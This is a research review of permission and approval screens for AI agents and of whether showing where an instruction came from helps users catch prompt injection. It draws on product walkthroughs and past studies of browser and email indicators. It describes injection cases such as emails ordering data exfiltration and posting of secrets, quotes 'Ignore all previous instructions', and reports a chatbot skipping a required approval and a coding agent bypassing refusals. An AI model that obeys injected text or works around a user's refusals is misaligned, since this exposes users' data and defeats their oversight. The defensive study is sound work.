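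6. "Your payment to Acme is a separate request". Somebody who only wants the invoice paid might otherwise approve the email for fear of holding up the payment. The software knows that the two are separate because the agent proposed them in separate tool calls.

7. "Agent's explanation (not checked)". This box stays closed unless the user opens it.

8. "If you allow this, whoever reads records@example.net will have three months of your bank statements". The software assembles this sentence from the recipient and the attachments, with no language model involved. It sits directly above the buttons, as in the Ledger, and describes the effect without calling it an attack.

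9. "Don't send" and "Send this email once". The first button is the default, so pressing Enter by accident sends nothing. The second covers only this message, and the software cancels the approval if the recipients, text or attachments change. Both buttons should ignore clicks for a moment after the screen appears, as browsers' security prompts do.

The fifth line is the hardest to fill in correctly. If the user had told the agent to follow the email, the line should read "an email that you told the agent to follow". If the agent had chosen the action itself, it should read "the agent, not you". If the software can't tell, it should read "unknown".

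On the same design, the payment screen would differ where it matters:

| Line | Forwarding | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who asked | an email from billing@acme.example, not you | you |
| Where it goes | records@example.net, taken from an email; never used before | account ending 4417, taken from an email; the account you paid last month |
| What goes | three months of bank statements | $1,200, taken from an email |

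If somebody had altered the account number, the first line of the payment screen would still correctly read "you". The second line would change to "not the account you paid last month". The user would have a reason to phone Acme before paying, using a number that didn't come from the email.

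## What do current AI agents show about the source of an action?

Commercial agents in 2026 often ask for approval before they act. Their makers document when these requests appear and which buttons they include, but rarely mention who asked for the action.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. It covers only proposals that let each user set the rules, which excludes CaMeL and the original FIDES, whose policies are part of the design. It classifies the proposals by how a user states a rule, how the software turns that rule into an internal policy, and how it enforces the policy. None of the categories covers whether a system shows the user where an instruction came from. Three proposals let users set rules through security labels, but users can often label only their own request, not outside data or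 tools.

The five products were the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner opened test accounts, gave the agents access to resources such as a Gmail account or a folder, and set them tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each permission setting, then revoked the permission to check whether the agent had lost access.

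The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval", and the browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. Claude's explanation may be wrong, since models are unreliable about their own reasons. If it is right, the product treated the prompt as a request for the action without showing the user that it had done so. This did little harm because the action only created a draft, but users who wanted to be asked every time had no setting for it.

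ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting. But when Michael and Roesner told it to send an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions", it refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. The wording seems to have triggered the check, even though the user had asked for the email. Confirming that the request came from the user would have removed most of the reason to refuse, unless OpenAI meant to protect the recipient's agent.

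Michael and Roesner found no permissions to set and no way to approve or deny actions in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent opened Gmail freely. However, OpenAI's help page for agent mode lists confirmations for "high-impact actions". Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI doesn't count opening Gmail as high-impact.

Twelve of the 21 proposals leave enforcement to ordinary code or to the user. The five products mostly offered a choice between frequent requests and review by another model, which users could not always see or turn off. The products did better than the proposals at letting users change permissions later, which only six proposals clearly allow. All five are closed source, so the walkthroughs can't show whether any product records sources internally.

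### Microsoft's label violations

Microsoft has added FIDES, the label system that Costa and colleagues designed, to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to the documentation as of June 2026, the feature is experimental and works only in Python.

A developer labels the data that each tool returns and states what each sensitive tool will accept. For example, the developer can prevent a tool that posts public comments from running after the agent has read anything private. The framework normally blocks a call that breaks one of these rules. If the developer turns on a setting called `approval_on_violation`, the framework asks the user for approval instead. The request shows the name of the tool and the label that caused the block. The framework takes both from its own records, not from the model's description of its actions.

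In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports in a public code repository, and a stranger's report contains an order to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the framework stops the comment and shows the user the commenting tool and the label "private". This usefully warns the user that secrets are about to become public, but it doesn't show that the stranger asked for the comment. A maintainer who had asked for the comment would see the same warning.

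In the Acme case, the requests for the payment and the forwarding could both carry the label "untrusted", as they could in any system that gives the whole context a single label. Microsoft acknowledges that the approvals are "coarse" and is considering a fuller answer to the question "why was I asked to approve this?"

The framework treats unlabeled tool output as untrusted and public, which Microsoft describes as failing closed. That description fits how it handles instructions, but the public default can expose secrets. If a developer forgot to label the tool that fetches bank statements, the statements would count as public, and a rule against sending out private data would not apply to them.

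### OpenAI's check on outgoing data

An attacker who can make an agent open a link can hide private data in the web address, which the site then records. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a check against this. The software looks up the exact address in an index of public web pages, which OpenAI builds without access to users' conversations. An address that is already public is unlikely to contain the user's private data, so the agent may open it. If the address isn't in the index, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user.

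The warning, titled "Check this link is safe", states that the link isn't verified and may share data from the conversation with another site. It shows the address and lets the user copy or open it.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 11, 2026) describes the purpose of the check more broadly. When information the assistant learned in a conversation would go to a third party, the software either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. OpenAI applied this to its Deep Research tool and its Atlas browser, which it later scheduled to stop working on August 9, 2026. Neither post mentions showing the user where the request for the transfer came from or specifies whether fixed code or a model writes the confirmation message.

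In one attack described in the March post, an email about a company restructuring told the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system", and claimed that the assistant had full authorization to do this. The attack worked in half of the tests. The user had asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee process, so somebody who saw a confirmation with the employee's name and address could easily mistake the transfer for part of that research. If the confirmation also showed that the request came from an email, the user would have a reason to check who sent it.

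The link check probably wouldn't cover the Acme forwarding if the agent used a connected mail app. The user might then see an approval card. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* described this card in September 2026 as showing the app and the proposed action. The buttons can include "Deny", "Allow once" and, for some personal accounts, "Always allow". The page lists sending an email as an action that may need additional review. It doesn't mention the source of an instruction or explain who writes the description of the action.

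### Confirmation steps in browser agents

OpenAI now also offers a browser that runs on a remote computer. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described three points at which the agent stops and waits for the user. By default, it asks before visiting a new website. It also pauses for the user to sign in, and it is designed to ask before an action that is hard to reverse or creates a commitment, such as a payment.

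The sign-in step is the best protected. The user sees the website's address and a preview of the form, and the model can't see the username or password typed there. Confirmations for consequential actions appear in the chat, where the agent also writes its ordinary messages. OpenAI doesn't publish the wording of these confirmations, explain whether the agent writes them, or mention the source of the instruction.

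As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that Claude may not take even with the user's permission, including "Completing instructions from emails or web content". This rule prohibits acting on instructions from those sources, but it doesn't require Claude to show the user where an instruction came from. The guide doesn't explain how Claude recognises such an instruction. Read literally, the rule would also forbid instructions that the user delegates, such as "do what Acme's email says". Another rule forbids purchases and financial transactions, so this agent couldn't pay the invoice at all.

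Users choose between approving each action, letting Claude review its own actions, and skipping approvals. The guide warns that nothing automatically checks Claude's actions if users skip approvals, so the rule about emails and web content presumably then depends on the model obeying it. In the newer version of the side panel, Claude reviews its own actions by default. If the user switches to manual approval there, each request offers "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" and "Deny". The guide doesn't give the rest of the request's text or state who writes it.

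In the older side panel, manual approval begins with a plan that Claude writes from the user's prompt. The plan lists the websites Claude will use and the approach it will take, and Claude must ask before departing from it. This gives the user some indirect evidence of where a request came from. Claude normally writes the plan before it opens those websites, so a later request outside the plan is more likely to come from something Claude has read since, or from Claude itself. The newer panel does not have this plan.

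Chrome uses more information about sources internally than its documentation describes showing to users. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that compares each proposed action with the user's goal. Like Agent-Sentry's judge, it receives only metadata about the action, not the outside text. When it rejects an action, it sends its reasons to the planning model, which can return control to the user after repeated failures. The critic could therefore stop the Acme forwarding without the user learning that the instruction came from an email.

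Chrome also limits which origins the agent may read from and which it may act on, although the first version used a single list for both. Even a complete record of origins would not show who asked for the forwarding, because emails from Acme and from a colleague have the same origin in a webmail account.

Chrome's agent asks for confirmation before it visits banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. In Google's illustration, the agent reaches a payment page, says it needs the user's help and offers a "Take over task" button. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, as of August 2026, tells users to review and confirm sensitive steps, again without mentioning the source of the request. Chrome also shows a work log of the agent's steps, which Google Cloud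 describes as its "exact logic". If the model writes this log, it has the same weakness as any other account an agent gives of itself.

### What software practitioners look for

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports how people who build software with agents handle permission requests. Between June and August, the researchers interviewed 18 users of tools such as Claude Code and Codex, half of them in Sweden. They then built a survey from the recurring answers. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

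Just under half of respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. Some look for a single detail, such as the file named in the request (31.8%) or its command or title (25.2%). Nobody in the reported results describes checking who asked for the action, which is unsurprising if their tools don't show it.

Instead, practitioners consider whether the request fits the task. Two thirds (67.3%) are less likely to grant a request that doesn't, and 63.6% look more closely at one they didn't expect. This would work for the Acme forwarding if the user noticed that paying an invoice doesn't require bank statements. It would work less well for the restructuring email, whose author had made the transfer look like part of the user's own work.

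Nearly everyone in the sample (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. This preference makes sense for preventing damage to files, but an agent can still receive instructions from outsiders through what it reads. The sample is probably more cautious about mail agents, because 58.9% would never let an agent see email or other personal information.

Two interviewees described problems that no outsider had caused. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The other refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach,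 because refusing one action may only lead the agent to try another way to do the same thing.

Among the respondents, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, and 45.8% wanted to see what it had accessed. But 42.1% sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or read only part of it because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. A longer log may therefore go unread, and a single line about the source on the approval screen would at least take less effort to read.

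These figures describe what people say they do. Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about agents. Survey respondents may also have overestimated their understanding, since 73.0% claimed to understand their agents fully, while almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding.

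### Products that track the source and products that show it

In the table, "not documented" means the maker's documentation doesn't mention the feature, so the product may still have it. The row for the Claude chatbot is based on Michael and Roesner's walkthrough, and the other rows are based on the makers' pages.

| Product and date | When it asks the user | What it tracks about source | What it shows about source | Who writes the request |
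| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Agent Framework with FIDES (June 2026) | a call breaks a label rule, if the developer has turned approvals on | a trust label and a confidentiality label on each piece of content | the label that caused the block, but not the email or page behind it | the framework supplies the tool name and label |
| Claude chatbot (May to July 2026) | some actions under "Needs approval" | possibly an inference that the prompt allowed the action | nothing when it skipped the request | unknown |
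| OpenAI's link check (January and March 2026) | an address isn't known to be public, or conversation data would leave | whether the address is public, but not who supplied it | not documented; shows the address or the data | not documented |
| ChatGPT app approvals (September 2026) | depends on the user's settings and the risk of the action | not documented | not documented; shows the app and the action | not documented |
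| ChatGPT cloud browser (late 2026) | new websites, sign-in, consequential actions | not documented | not documented | not documented |
| Claude in Chrome (August 2026) | depends on the mode; some sensitive actions always need permission | a rule against instructions from emails and web pages, by an undocumented method | not documented | Claude writes the plan in the older panel; otherwise not documented |
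| Gemini in Chrome (December 2025 and August 2026) | sensitive sites, sign-in, consequential actions | the origins the agent may use, and whether each action serves the user's goal | not documented; the work log lists steps | not documented |

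## Did source labels change decisions in browsers, email and software installs?

Browsers and email programs have shown people sources for decades. Researchers have tested several of these displays, and most changed people's decisions very little. Results tend to look better in experiments that recorded only what people said they would do, or whether they could spot a label when asked, than in experiments that recorded what people did.

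### Missing signs on a bank's website

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to log in to its website and look up details such as the date of their last statement. The bank used a kind of source label called a site-authentication image, a picture that each customer had chosen in advance and that the bank displayed above the password box. A fake site was not supposed to be able to show this picture, so the bank told customers never to enter their password if it was missing.

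Twenty-eight participants used their own accounts, and the other 39 played a doctor with a test account. Software on the laptop altered the bank's pages on three successive logins and recorded whether each person submitted a password. First it removed the padlock and the "https" in the address, which show that the connection is encrypted and that the server holds a certificate for that address. Then it replaced the chosen picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. Finally it replaced the login page with a full-page browser warning.

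| What the participant saw | Entered the password, everyone | Entered the password, own account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No chosen picture, and a notice about an upgrade | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| A full-page warning before the login page | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

Nearly everyone accepted the upgrade notice, even though "maintenance" was misspelled in it. A real attacker could use the same trick, since anyone who forges a page can also add an excuse for whatever is missing from it.

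The warning page worked much better, although more than a third of the people using their own accounts clicked through it. It covered the login form, explained that somebody might be trying to deceive the user, and recommended closing the page. Everyone saw the three changes in the same order, so some people may have become suspicious by the third. Few had seen such a warning before, which probably also made it more effective. Schechter and colleagues therefore don't compare the three signs directly, but the order alone can't easily explain the gap between 2 and 14 refusals among people using their own accounts.

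Most participants were students at Harvard, and three people refused to take part because of security concerns, so the sample may leave out the most careful customers. Participants playing a role were less careful than those with their own money at stake. Telling some of the role-players that their character worried about security made no detectable difference.

The picture also falsely reassured one participant, who ignored the browser's warning because the correct picture appeared afterwards. Bank of America told its customers that if they recognised their picture, they would "know for sure" that they were at the real site. This was wrong, because an attacker who relays messages between the customer and the bank can obtain the picture and display it.

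### The company name in the address bar

Browsers later tried a more informative label. To get an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, a website's owner has to prove its legal identity to a certificate company. Browsers used to display the owner's legal name and country beside the address, so a PayPal customer would see "PayPal, Inc. [US]".

Google tested whether anybody relied on the name. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid it from 1% of the users of its main release and kept showing it to another 1%. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) compared what the two groups did on sites with these certificates. Each group contained millions of copies of the browser in everyday use.

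| On sites with an EV certificate | Name shown | Name hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used, when the browser offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Visits ended by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Information panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The panel opened when somebody clicked on the name or the padlock, and people who could see the name rarely did anything once the panel was open. They may have been curious, or may have clicked the name by accident because it was a large target. For forms, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.30 percentage points fewer submissions to 0.37 more, so any effect of hiding the name was tiny.

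Among the 20 most visited sites with these certificates, one did have fewer visits when Chrome hid the name, at 14.3 per user compared with 18.6 when Chrome showed it. The difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but the figures don't account for how much each person browsed overall.

The experiment used only genuine sites. Hiding the company name imitated a perfect copy of a site, where the missing name would be the only clue. If people had been checking for the name, some should have held back. The experiment doesn't cover someone who notices a strange address and then looks for the company name to check the site. It also couldn't detect subtler reactions, such as typing a throwaway password. Even so, it is the strongest evidence here that an accurate, prominent source label can have almost no influence on what people do.

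Thompson and colleagues also ran surveys asking people how comfortable they would feel logging in. In one, 592 Americans saw a PayPal login page and 650 people in Britain saw one from HSBC. Some versions showed the wrong country beside the company's name, such as Russia or Mexico. At most 8% of any group mentioned that the country looked strange, and showing the wrong country made no significant difference to reported comfort. The wrong country was a realistic clue, because a researcher had already obtained a certificate for a second "Stripe, Inc." by registering a company of that name in another American state.

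In another survey, Americans saw a Google sign-in page at an address that belonged to tinyurl.com. Asked to identify the website, 85% answered Google and 13% named the site in the address. One person felt very comfortable about logging in because the address looked the way a Google address should. Thompson and colleagues tried seven ways of displaying the address, several of which emphasised the part that identifies the site, but none made people significantly less comfortable about logging in.

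Many people in these surveys mentioned the padlock as a reason to trust the site. But a padlock shows that the connection is encrypted, and a thief's website can be encrypted too. Ma, Reynolds and colleagues sent phishing emails to 266 people and recorded their clicks. When the link led to an HTTPS address, 72.0% clicked, compared with 60.0% for plain HTTP. The sample is too small to make much of the exact gap, but the label didn't put people off.

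### What browsers did with the name

Safari had already stopped showing company names. In August, O'Brien (2019) announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* that Chrome would move the name into the panel that opens from the padlock, starting with version 77. According to the PKI Consortium's *Say goodbye to online brand protection* (2019), which objected to the change, Chrome made it on September 10 and Firefox scheduled a similar one for October 22.

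Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* acknowledges that no single study proves the label completely ineffective or impossible to improve. But it argues that the research as a whole, together with Chrome's design principles, justifies removing the label from the most visible part of the browser.

In *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them*, Callan (2019) replied that browsers should find better ways to use the verified information. Callan worked for Sectigo, which sells certificates, so he had a commercial interest in keeping the name visible. Thompson and colleagues all worked for Google, which was deciding about its own product. Callan has a point, because the experiment tested only the existing design. But the surveys give little reason to expect much from minor changes to the wording or layout.

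Chrome moved towards labelling problems, such as marking unencrypted pages "not secure" (The Register, 2019). Thompson and colleagues illustrated the idea in their talk slides with two dashboard lights, "check engine" and "engine OK". A driver will probably notice a "check engine" light coming on, but few would notice an "engine OK" light going out.

### Highlighting what an extension added to a page

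Browser extensions can change the pages a person visits, and some insert advertisements that the website's owner never agreed to. On a shop's site, these advertisements look like an ordinary part of the page. Software can't simply remove everything extensions add, because people install some of them, such as translators, note-taking tools and ad blockers, to change pages.

In *Identifying Extension-based Ad Injection via Fine-grained Web Content Provenance*, Arshad, Kharraz and Robertson (2018) describe OriginTracer, a modified version of the browser that Chrome is built on. It records the source of every element on a page, such as an image or a block of text, as a set of labels:

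- An element in the page that the shop sent has the label {shop}.
- An element added by an advertising network's script, which the shop's page loaded, has {shop, advertising network}.
- An element added by an extension has {extension}.
- A shop element that the extension has altered has {shop, extension}.

Scripts pass their labels on to whatever they create or change, which is called label propagation. The shop's label stays on anything the shop included, even through a chain of several scripts, so the browser can distinguish an advertisement the shop agreed to from one an extension inserted. OriginTracer draws a colored border around anything whose labels include an extension, and the user can hover over it to see the main source. Arshad and colleagues chose not to show the whole chain because they thought it would overwhelm most people.

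Eighty students took part in the test of the border. Each first visited Amazon, Walmart and Alibaba using three ordinary browsers, each with a different ad-injecting extension. The researchers asked whether anything on each page did not seem to belong to the website. Despite this strong hint, many students missed the advertisements. In one group of 40, 34 students found none of the three advertisements that an extension had inserted on Amazon's page. About half of all participants said they might click on advertisements.

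The researchers then explained what OriginTracer was for. For each student, they chose one of the extensions whose advertisements the student had mostly missed, switched on the border, and asked the student to find the inserted content on one of the three sites. Students found a significantly larger share of it than before (p = 4.9 × 10⁻⁷). A few still missed some because they didn't notice the border, which suggests its color or style needed work.

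This shows that people can use such a label when somebody has told them what it means and asked them to look for it. The size of the improvement is less certain. The students had already had practice, and they were retested on the extension they had done worst with, where people tend to do better the second time even without help. No group repeated the task without the border. The study also compared one extension on one site with an average over three extensions and three sites.

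Arshad and colleagues wanted to learn whether the border makes people less likely to click on inserted advertisements, but they never counted clicks with the border on. Most students said they would use the tool, which is again a stated intention. A separate group of 13 students browsed with it for several hours and ran into few serious faults. Pages took about 10.5% longer to load with the tool.

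OriginTracer's main encouraging result for AI agents is that the software could track who had added what on a busy page without judging whether the addition was wanted. It would be harder to put a border around the order in Acme's email to forward the bank statements, because every line of the message has the same source.

### A warning about unverified senders

An email's "From" line is a source label that the sender writes. The standard protocol for sending mail doesn't check it, so anyone can send a message that appears to come from someone else. Additional systems let the owner of a domain (the part of the address after the @) sign its messages cryptographically or publish a list of servers that may send its mail. A receiving service can then check a message, but many domains don't use these systems or don't specify what should happen when a check fails.

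In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) sent forged messages to accounts they had opened at 35 popular email services. Thirty-three of the services delivered forgeries to the inbox under at least some conditions, and only nine ever displayed a warning. Gmail, for instance, replaced the sender's picture with a red question mark.

Some email services made the forgery more convincing. When the forged address matched one of the user's contacts, 25 services added details such as the contact's photograph, name card or earlier messages. One, Seznam, put a green tick and the words "trusted address" beside a forged address. These services looked up the address in the "From" line and displayed what they knew about its real owner, without checking that the owner had sent the message.

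Hu and Wang ran two experiments on whether a written warning about the sender helps. In the first, 425 people recruited online played an office worker and looked at screenshots of emails, including one of four phishing messages. Half saw the phishing message with a warning. All participants then ticked what they would do from a list that included clicking the link. For all four phishing messages, the share who chose to click was lower with the warning, by 12.3% to 37.9%.

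The preprint doesn't state whether these reductions are relative or in percentage points, but they are almost certainly in points. Without the warning, between 20% and 44% of people chose to click, depending on the message. A relative reduction of 12.3% would therefore be about five points at most. That is far too small to be statistically significant in groups of 46 to 65 people, yet Hu and Wang report significant differences for all four. The largest drop, 37.9 points, must belong to the only message with a click rate above 37.9%. The warning would have cut that rate from 44% to about 6%, a very large effect for a line of text.

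The second experiment sent much the same message to people who didn't know they were being tested. Hu and Wang recruited 488 Yahoo Mail users for what appeared to be a survey about email habits and paid them when it was over. Ten days later, they sent each person whose mail settings allowed tracking a message that appeared to come from the support team of Amazon Mechanical Turk, the website where they had found the survey. Half of the messages contained the warning. An invisible image recorded who opened the email, and a harmless link recorded who clicked.

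| | No warning | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened the email | 94 | 86 |
| Clicked on the link | 46 | 32 |
| Share of openers who clicked | 48.9% | 37.2% |

The warning may have helped, but the difference could also be chance (p = 0.13). A rough calculation from these counts suggests the real effect could be anything from 3 points more clicking to 26 points less. A drop of nearly 38 points, as in the first experiment, is very unlikely. People going through five screenshots for a survey have time to read a warning and no particular reason to open the link. Hu and Wang also think people in the second experiment were caught off guard.

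In the first experiment, the warning also reduced clicks when it was put on a legitimate message. This is expected if people treat the warning as a reason to avoid the message, but it means some of the protection comes from people ignoring mail they might have wanted.

Many companies add an "external sender" banner to every message from outside. That banner carries less information than the one Hu and Wang tested, because it would appear on Acme's genuine invoices as well as on any forgery. It could expose someone impersonating a colleague from an outside address, but it gives no new information to the user in the Acme case, who already knows that Acme is another company.

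### The publisher's name in an install dialog

When a person installs software, the operating system can show the name of the company that signed it. The name appears in the same dialog as the "Install" button, but people can press the button without reading it.

In the 2013 paper *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues designed "attractors", changes to a dialog that draw attention to its most important information. Some only change the dialog's appearance, for example by highlighting the publisher's name. Others also disable the risky button for a while, so the user has nothing to do but look at the name.

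Three experiments compared these designs, and each participant saw only one. In the first two, people doing an online task saw what looked like a request to install a browser plug-in. Those whose dialog delayed them were less likely than a control group to ignore signs that the software might be harmful. This result measures behavior, because the participants believed they were deciding whether to install something.

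In the third, more abstract experiment, people responded to the same dialog many times before the researchers changed a text field in it to see who would notice. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by the same group, describes this experiment as artificial. People have to notice that a field has changed before they can use a source label, but they can read an unfamiliar company's name and still install the software.

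### From a warning to a block

When a browser or mail program on Windows saves a file from the internet, it can attach a source label called the Mark of the Web. This small hidden record gives the zone the file came from and sometimes the web address. Windows uses the mark to decide whether to warn someone who opens a downloaded program, and Microsoft Office uses it to decide whether to open a document in a restricted, read-only mode.

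Macros show how Microsoft's use of the mark changed. A macro is a small program inside a document, and for years criminals sent invoices and delivery notes containing harmful macros. At first, Office disabled the macro and displayed a yellow bar with an "Enable Content" button. The criminals responded by adding instructions to the document, often made to look like a message from Microsoft, that told readers to press the button to see the text. The bar was genuine and appeared where and when it should, but the attacker's message was larger and gave readers a reason to press the button.

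In 2022, Microsoft began to block macros by default in files that carry the mark, so the source label now has an effect even if nobody reads it. The bar is now red and links to an explanation, but it has no button to run the macro. A user can still remove the mark in the file's properties, which takes several steps outside the document.

This was a product change, not an experiment, so it can't show how many people would have pressed the old button. The change also blocks harmless macros. A spreadsheet from a colleague at another company may stop working, because the mark records how the file arrived, not whether the user wanted the macro to run.

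The block works only if the file carries the mark. Criminals began to send their files inside disk images and archives, because some programs did not copy the mark from the container to the files extracted from it. Similar failures of label propagation can also occur when an agent passes data from one tool to another.

### Why some labels worked better than others

The clearest pattern in these experiments is that people seldom notice when a reassuring sign has gone.

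| Label | What people see when something is wrong | Result | What the experiment measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padlock and "https" (2007) | nothing | 0 of 63 withheld their password | behavior |
| Customer's chosen picture | nothing, or an excuse | 2 of 60 withheld their password | behavior |
| Full-page browser warning | a warning in place of the login form | 27 of 57 withheld their password | behavior, after two earlier clues |
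| Company name in the address bar | nothing, or a different company's name | no change in forms, card use or downloads | behavior, on genuine sites |
| Border around an extension's additions | a border on the added content | students found more of the advertisements | recognition, after an explanation |
| Warning about an unverified sender | a line of text in the message | 37.2% clicked, against 48.9% | behavior; could be chance |
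| Install dialog that delays the user | the publisher's name, with the button disabled | fewer people ignored signs of harm | behavior |

The chosen picture failed despite having two features that designers usually recommend. It appeared directly above the password box, and the bank had told customers exactly what to do if it was missing. When the picture was missing, 58 of 60 people still typed their password. Position and clear instructions don't seem to help much if people first have to notice an empty space.

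A label that appears when something is wrong is better, but the email experiment suggests that it isn't enough. A reader can skip a line of text above a message and go straight to the link. The full-page warning and the delayed install button both briefly stopped people from continuing, and the warning page also recommended something safe to do. None of the experiments varied these features one at a time, so they can't show how much each contributed. Thompson and colleagues reach a similar view from a wider set of studies and recommend active warnings over passive signs of identity.

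An approval screen for an AI agent has one advantage over the address bar, because it interrupts the user at the moment of decision, but it could still repeat the older mistakes. A product might put a tick and the words "you asked for this" on every action the user requested and leave the line blank on the others. The request to forward the bank statements would then differ from the payment only by a missing tick. The padlock and the company name also relied on users noticing when they were missing. The screen has to show the words "an email asked for this, not you" on the forwarding request itself.

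Designers also need to be careful about how they display the source's name. Showing Acme's logo and the user's past correspondence with Acme, as email services did for forged contacts, might make the forwarding look more legitimate. The sender of the email can also prepare the user for the label, as attackers who wrote harmful documents did with the yellow bar. A sentence such as "your assistant will ask you to confirm that this request came from us" would make an accurate warning look like the next step in paying the invoice.

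## Do approval screens with more evidence change decisions about AI agents?

The user study of the Cumulative Consent Ledger tested whether people make better decisions when an approval screen shows them more evidence. The earlier tests of the Verifiable Action Card used a short program in place of a human user.

### Four screens for the same kinds of request

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four screens:

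- The conventional screen had only a short description of the action.
- The detailed screen added the exact arguments of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log screen added the user's original instruction and a full list of the agent's earlier steps in order of time.
- The Ledger had the same facts as the log screen, organized around a statement of the consequence.

After two practice requests, each person approved or refused 12 more. Six were harmless, and the six harmful ones broke a restriction that the user had set. Twenty people used each screen, which gave 120 decisions on harmful requests and 120 on harmless ones per screen, and 960 decisions in total. The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful requests that people approved.

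| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The unsafe approval rate fell by 22.5 points between the conventional screen and the log, and by another 8.3 points with the Ledger. The paper gives no confidence interval for the 22.5-point drop. If every decision were independent, the interval would be about 10 to 35 points. The real range is wider because each person made six of these decisions, but the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

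It is harder to tell which information helped, because the log screen added the user's restriction and the history together. The conventional and detailed screens left out the restriction, and a reviewer can't see that a file breaks the rule "summary totals only" without knowing the rule. If the restriction made most of the difference, a designer could get much of the benefit by adding one line that quotes the user's request.

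The comparison between the log and the Ledger is cleaner, since both contain the same facts. People approved 39 harmful requests with the log and 29 with the Ledger. After adjusting for the type of task, the length of the workflow, the order of the requests, and differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues found that the Ledger's rate was 7.9 points lower. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the data fit a large benefit, no benefit, or a slight harm.

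The study was too small to settle this. With 120 harmful requests per screen, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 points, and repeated decisions by the same people lower that chance. It would usually miss a true benefit of 8 points. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister the study (publicly commit to their analyses in advance), and they call the results exploratory. They don't say that they assigned people to the screens at random.

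Approvals of harmless requests fell slightly as the evidence grew. After adjustment, they were 1.7 points lower with the Ledger than with the log, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 higher, so the Ledger may prevent some legitimate work. The Ledger took twice as long as the conventional screen but about five seconds less than the log. This time difference was the only difference between the log and the Ledger whose reported interval excluded zero, and it barely did.

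Half of the requests were harmful, which gave people a reason to keep reading. A user who meets one attack in several hundred requests is unlikely to spend 33 seconds on each. Hossain and colleagues expect the main risk in that case to be habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message they have seen many times. The Ledger's statements were also correct every time in this study. In a separate test, the monitor behind them missed seven of 120 violations and returned "unknown" for another six.

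When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the Ledger and the log each let through 7 of 30 harmful requests. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. As the paper describes them, none of the four screens had a line stating who had asked for the action.

### Warnings while people are busy with a task

People in the Ledger study knew that their job was to judge requests. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice an attack while doing something else. They recruited 303 people online and had each of them use an agent for three tasks from a set of nine, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and every task contained an attack. In the mail task, which is close to the Acme case, a planted email told the agent to collect personal information from other messages, send it to the attacker, and delete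 both the request and the reply.

Each person saw one of three kinds of warning, so there was no comparison group without one. Some got a single notice at the start, and others got a reminder beside every response from the agent. The rest got an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious and stayed up until they acknowledged it.

The researchers later asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. The rate of perceived risk was 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Correct descriptions of the attack rose from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert.

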